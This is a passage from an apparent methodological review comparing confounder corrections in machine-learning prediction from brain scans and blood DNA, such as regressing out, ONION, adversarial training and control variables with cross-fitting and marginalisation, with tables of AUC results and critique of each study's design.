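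Regressing out left a large gap between the hospitals. Rao and colleagues suggest that a linear adjustment may have been unsuitable, but the adjustment may also have overcompensated. People from Guy's were older in the training samples, so the average difference between the hospitals' scans partly reflected age. Subtracting that difference makes people from Guy's look too young. This fits the pattern of errors, which shifted in favour of Guy's among younger people and against it among older ones.

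The extra predictor made the model less accurate in both experiments. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the combination of a linear model, which only approximates the true relationship, and confounded training data, which make the model fit the wrong people best. In their simulation, the extra predictor did no harm when the model had the right form.

With the real scans, even the right form might not have been enough. Rao and colleagues selected training examples by both sex and score, so the samples overstated men's scores relative to women's even among people with identical scans. A model given sex as an input learns to add points for men, which is wrong for the test group. Averaging each prediction over both sexes, known as marginalising, would have cancelled this addition, but they used each person's own sex.

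More and colleagues consider adding confounders as extra predictors unsuitable for predictive modelling, because it controls for confounding within a sample instead of in new data. They did not test this approach, and marginalisation addresses at least part of their objection.

Weighting gave exactly the same predictions as no correction in nine of the 16 training samples. Rao and colleagues suspect that the large number of features weakened its effect. Each scan had more than 150,000 features, so a linear model can fit 100 people almost exactly, and changing how much each person's error counts then makes little difference.

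The study tested one binary confounder at a time, on small samples. It also fitted the regression to the training and test data together, which can distort the results.

### Correcting the inputs or the predictions

Regressing a confounder out of each input can also fail because a model may use information that the regression cannot remove. In *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020) propose controlling for the confounder in the finished predictions instead. Their method divides a model's performance into a part that the confounder can explain and a part independent of it. They report that it worked correctly on real and simulated data, even where correcting the inputs produced false positives. Hamdan and colleagues likewise found that regressing out a confounder can leak it into the features.

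The earlier example, where X = Z + U and Y = X + Z + noise, illustrates such a division. If the noise has variance 1, a model that receives only X explains 75% of the variance in Y. The confounder Z alone explains 67%, and X and Z together explain 83%. The model therefore adds about 17 percentage points to what Z explains, and the other 58 of its 75 points overlap with Z.

As with the partial confounder test, this kind of control gives the same result whether the model has learned the biased slope of 1.5 or the correct slope of 1. It can therefore show that a model's predictions contain information beyond the confounder, but it doesn't correct the model. Dinga and colleagues' comparison is evidence against trusting a score obtained after correcting the inputs, but it doesn't show which method produces the best predictor.

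### Removing a direction or training an adversary

Liu, Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the Generalization Gap*, compared adversarial training with a data correction called ONION, which finds the direction in feature space that varies most closely with the confounder and removes it from everyone's features. ONION is similar to regressing out the confounder, but it does not need the confounder's value for a new patient.

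The task was to detect cancer from DNA in the blood of 520 patients and 214 healthy people. The researchers counted DNA fragments from 61,775 stretches of the genome. In one experiment, they made sex a confounder by randomly removing 90% of the men with cancer and 90% of the healthy women from the training data. In a second, the confounder was GC bias, a technical distortion that depends on the fragments' chemical composition.

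Each model was tested on the whole test set and on a subset confounded in the same way as the training data. The reference model used prior knowledge of the confounder, either by leaving out the sex chromosomes or by applying a standard correction for GC bias.

| Method | Sex: AUC on whole test set | Sex: AUC on confounded subset | GC bias: AUC on whole test set | GC bias: AUC on confounded subset |
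|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Logistic regression with ONION | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Small neural network | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Small neural network with adversary | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Reference | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

On the whole test set, ONION improved its classifier more than the adversary did in both experiments. However, the two corrections were applied to different classifiers. The logistic regression received all the fragment counts, while the network received only 200 summaries of them. The two classifiers scored similarly on the whole test set before correction, which makes the comparison fairer, but the summaries may have lost some signs of cancer.

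ONION also seems to have overcompensated for sex, much as regressing out did in Rao and colleagues' study. Its AUC fell from 0.91 on the whole test set to 0.68 on the subset, where most of the cancer patients were women and most of the healthy people were men. The two AUCs would have been about equal if its scores had been unrelated to sex among people with the same diagnosis. The drop suggests that ONION gave men higher scores than women with the same diagnosis, probably because most of the women in the training data had cancer, so the direction it removed as "sex" included some signs of cancer.

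This mistake may have raised the AUC on the whole test set. Men made up 53% of the cancer patients in the study but 27% of the healthy people. If the test sets had the same proportions, ranking every man above every woman would give an AUC of 0.63. The adversarial network was less accurate on the whole test set, but its AUC was almost the same on the subset. So the experiment doesn't show that removing a direction is generally better than adversarial training.

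### Control variables in simulated images

Pfeuffer and colleagues compared their control-variable method with a wider range of alternatives. They began with simulated images containing three spots, whose brightness they set as follows:

- v<sub>1</sub> is the average of the confounder Z and a random number, and does not affect the outcome.
- v<sub>2</sub> is also the average of Z and a random number, but does affect the outcome, so it carries a mediated effect.
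- v<sub>3</sub> is random and affects the outcome.

All the random numbers, and Z itself, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is:

Y = v<sub>2</sub> + v<sub>3</sub> + β<sub>Z</sub>Z + noise

The image's direct effect is v<sub>2</sub> + v<sub>3</sub>, apart from a constant, and β<sub>Z</sub> is the strength of the confounder's direct effect. For each setting, the researchers trained models on 50 separate data sets and varied the number of training images from 400 to 25,600.

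#### Sample size and strength of confounding

By the theorem on omitted variable bias, a network that receives only these images would estimate the image's effect with an average squared error of about 0.058β<sub>Z</sub>², even with unlimited data. This error is nearly half the variance of the true effect (0.125) when β<sub>Z</sub> is 1, and more than seven times that variance when β<sub>Z</sub> is 4.

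The trained networks followed this pattern. Regressing Z out of the finished prediction removed its correlation with Z but left the estimate of the residual effect biased. When the researchers refitted the last layer with Z as a control variable, both bias and random error fell as the number of images grew, regardless of β<sub>Z</sub>.

The refit also converged on the true effects with fewer images than the other methods. These included training the image network and the confounder's term together, penalising correlation between the two terms, and regressing Z out of the learned features before refitting the last layer. The researchers tuned the methods separately and used the true effect to choose the strength of the correlation penalty, which should have favoured the penalty method.

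Joint training was sensitive to the size of the network. When Pfeuffer and colleagues varied the backbone from about 9,000 to 531,000 parameters, the refit's error hardly changed, while joint training had a larger error at every sample size and gave less regular results.

#### More confounders and other difficulties

The refit needed more images as the number of confounders grew, for both the direct and the residual effect.

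It also needed more images to estimate the direct effect when the image showed the confounder more clearly. When the first spot showed Z exactly, the estimate of the direct effect never converged, as the theory of concurvity predicts. The estimate of the residual effect was unaffected.

More data can make the estimate worse if the model uses the wrong form for the control variable. In one simulation, the effect of the confounder Z followed a sine wave. Fitting a flexible curve for Z gave good estimates, but with a straight line, the bias in the image's estimated effect grew with the number of images. The backbone can use the image to learn the part of the confounder's effect that the line leaves out, and it does so better with more data. When noise was added to the recorded confounder, controlling for it removed only part of the bias, as in the earlier worked example.

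The simulated effects are additive, as the method assumes, so these experiments do not show how well it would work if the image and the confounder interacted.

### Control variables in UK Biobank scans

Pfeuffer and colleagues then trained networks to recognise heavy drinkers from real brain scans. They had 14,617 people for training and 4,505 for testing, and created the confounding by resampling them. In the confounded training data, being 0.9 standard deviations older divided the odds of heavy drinking by about 7.4. Sex had an equally strong effect and served as the signal. They trained each network on 5,000 resampled people and tested it on 2,500 others, among whom age and drinking were unrelated.

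The table shows the average AUC over five repetitions. Methods that use a person's age have two scores after confounded training, one for the prediction made with the person's own age and one for the marginalised prediction. The scores for these methods after balanced training are also marginalised.

| Method | Balanced training | Confounded training, own age | Confounded training, marginalised |
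|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.702 | Age not used | 0.614 |
| Control variable, same data for backbone and last layer | 0.691 | 0.611 | 0.635 |
| Control variable, single split | 0.677 | 0.569 | 0.666 |
| Control variable, two-fold cross-fitting | 0.701 | 0.569 | 0.685 |
| Control variable, three-fold cross-fitting | 0.710 | 0.560 | 0.686 |
| Age as an extra input to the network | 0.708 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
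| Age regressed out of the prediction | 0.702 | 0.631 | 0.614 |
| Age regressed out of the learned features, then refit | 0.694 | 0.638 | 0.624 |
| LEACE, then refit | 0.693 | Age not used | 0.642 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 0.645 | Age not used | 0.672 |

Training on confounded data lowered the uncorrected network's AUC by 0.088. The control variable with three-fold cross-fitting recovered 0.072 of that loss, deep feature reweighting recovered 0.058, LEACE recovered 0.028, and regressing age out of the learned features recovered 0.010. Giving the network age as an extra input did not help.

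Using three folds instead of two hardly changed the average AUC, but the standard deviation across repetitions fell from 0.012 to 0.003. The training time for each repetition rose from about 40 to 100 minutes.

#### Why marginalisation matters

The control-variable model that scored 0.686 scored 0.560 when given each person's own age. Its estimate of the scan's effect was the same in both cases. But it had correctly learned that older people in the training data drank less, so it gave older people lower scores. Age and drinking were unrelated in the test data, so this changed people's ranking for a reason unrelated to their drinking.

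A simple calculation gives a drop of similar size. A network that recognised sex perfectly and used nothing else from the scan would have an AUC of about 0.73 on the test data. If its score also included the age effect from the training data, the AUC would fall to about 0.62.

Marginalisation can also undo a correction. Regressing age out of the prediction raised the AUC from 0.614 to 0.631, but averaging over age returned it to exactly 0.614. The correction subtracts an amount that depends on a person's age, and averaging over the same ages for everyone replaces this with an adjustment that leaves the uncorrected network's ranking unchanged. The AUC calculated with each person's own age is therefore a fairer measure of this method, and arguably also of regressing age out of the learned features. Both methods still scored well below 0.686.

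#### Cross-fitting accounts for much of the lead

The methods did not all use the training data in the same way. LEACE and regressing the confounder out of the learned features both used one backbone and refitted its last layer on the same people. With this setup, the control variable scored 0.635, slightly below LEACE's 0.642. Deep feature reweighting trained the backbone on one half of the data and the last layer on the other. With a single split of this kind, the control variable scored 0.666, slightly below deep feature reweighting's 0.672.

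The control variable outperformed the other methods only with cross-fitting, which uses all the data in both stages and averages the predictions of two or three networks. Researchers could also apply cross-fitting to LEACE and deep feature reweighting, but Pfeuffer and colleagues did not test this. Their results support combining the control variable with cross-fitting, but don't show that a control variable is better than the alternatives when everything else is equal.

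Another disadvantage of deep feature reweighting is that it required the researchers to divide age into five bands. After balanced training, its scores also varied much more between repetitions than those of any other method.

#### Which effect the score rewards

The signal in this experiment was largely sex. After balanced training, the uncorrected network's AUC was 0.702, below the 0.73 that perfect recognition of sex would give, so the network may have learned little about alcohol's effects on the brain. Researchers who study those effects would treat sex as another confounder. The experiment is a valid test of whether a method can discard one variable and keep another, but it provides little evidence about whether a method can find subtle signs of disease.

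The comparison also hardly tests the claim that decorrelation removes real signal. Pfeuffer and colleagues generated age and sex independently, so almost none of the signal from sex was a mediated effect of age that decorrelation could remove. Decorrelation could remove more real signal in a task such as predicting dementia.

The ranking also depends on the test data. Age and drinking were unrelated in the test data, which favored methods that ignored age. If the two had been related as they were in the training data, the uncorrected network would probably have done better than most of the corrected ones.

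Pfeuffer and colleagues were also testing their own method. They used one confounder, which they had created and measured accurately, and the ranking could change with several. The UK Biobank comparison also left out adversarial training, which Vento and colleagues found hard to apply to several confounders at once.

### The missing comparison

The UK Biobank table compares several corrections inside the model, but none of its methods regresses age out of the scans before training, which is the most common way to correct the data. The two regression methods correct the learned features or the finished prediction, after the backbone has learned from confounded data. Deep feature reweighting balances only the data for the last layer.

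A search found no study of deep networks that compares using a control variable with regressing the confounder out of the images before training. Some published comparisons come close. Rao and colleagues tested both ideas, but with linear models and without marginalisation. Chyzhyk and colleagues compared versions of regressing out with each other and with their isolating test, but not with a correction inside the model. In the ABCD experiment, Shah and colleagues compared regressing puberty out of the pixels with several corrections inside the network, none of which was a control variable.

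As Zhang and colleagues also note, linear regression may miss non-linear relationships, so regressing age out of the scans would probably do poorly in the UK Biobank experiment. Balancing the data for the whole network would be a stronger alternative. *Uncontrolled eating and sensation-seeking partially explain the prediction of future binge drinking* cites an earlier comparison on a similar task, predicting binge drinking from brain structure, in which repeating examples from under-represented groups worked better than discarding examples or regressing out. A direct test could use the same resampled scans to train one network on balanced data, another on scans with age regressed out, and a third with age as a control variable. Each approach should have the same amount of data and the same number of networks to average.
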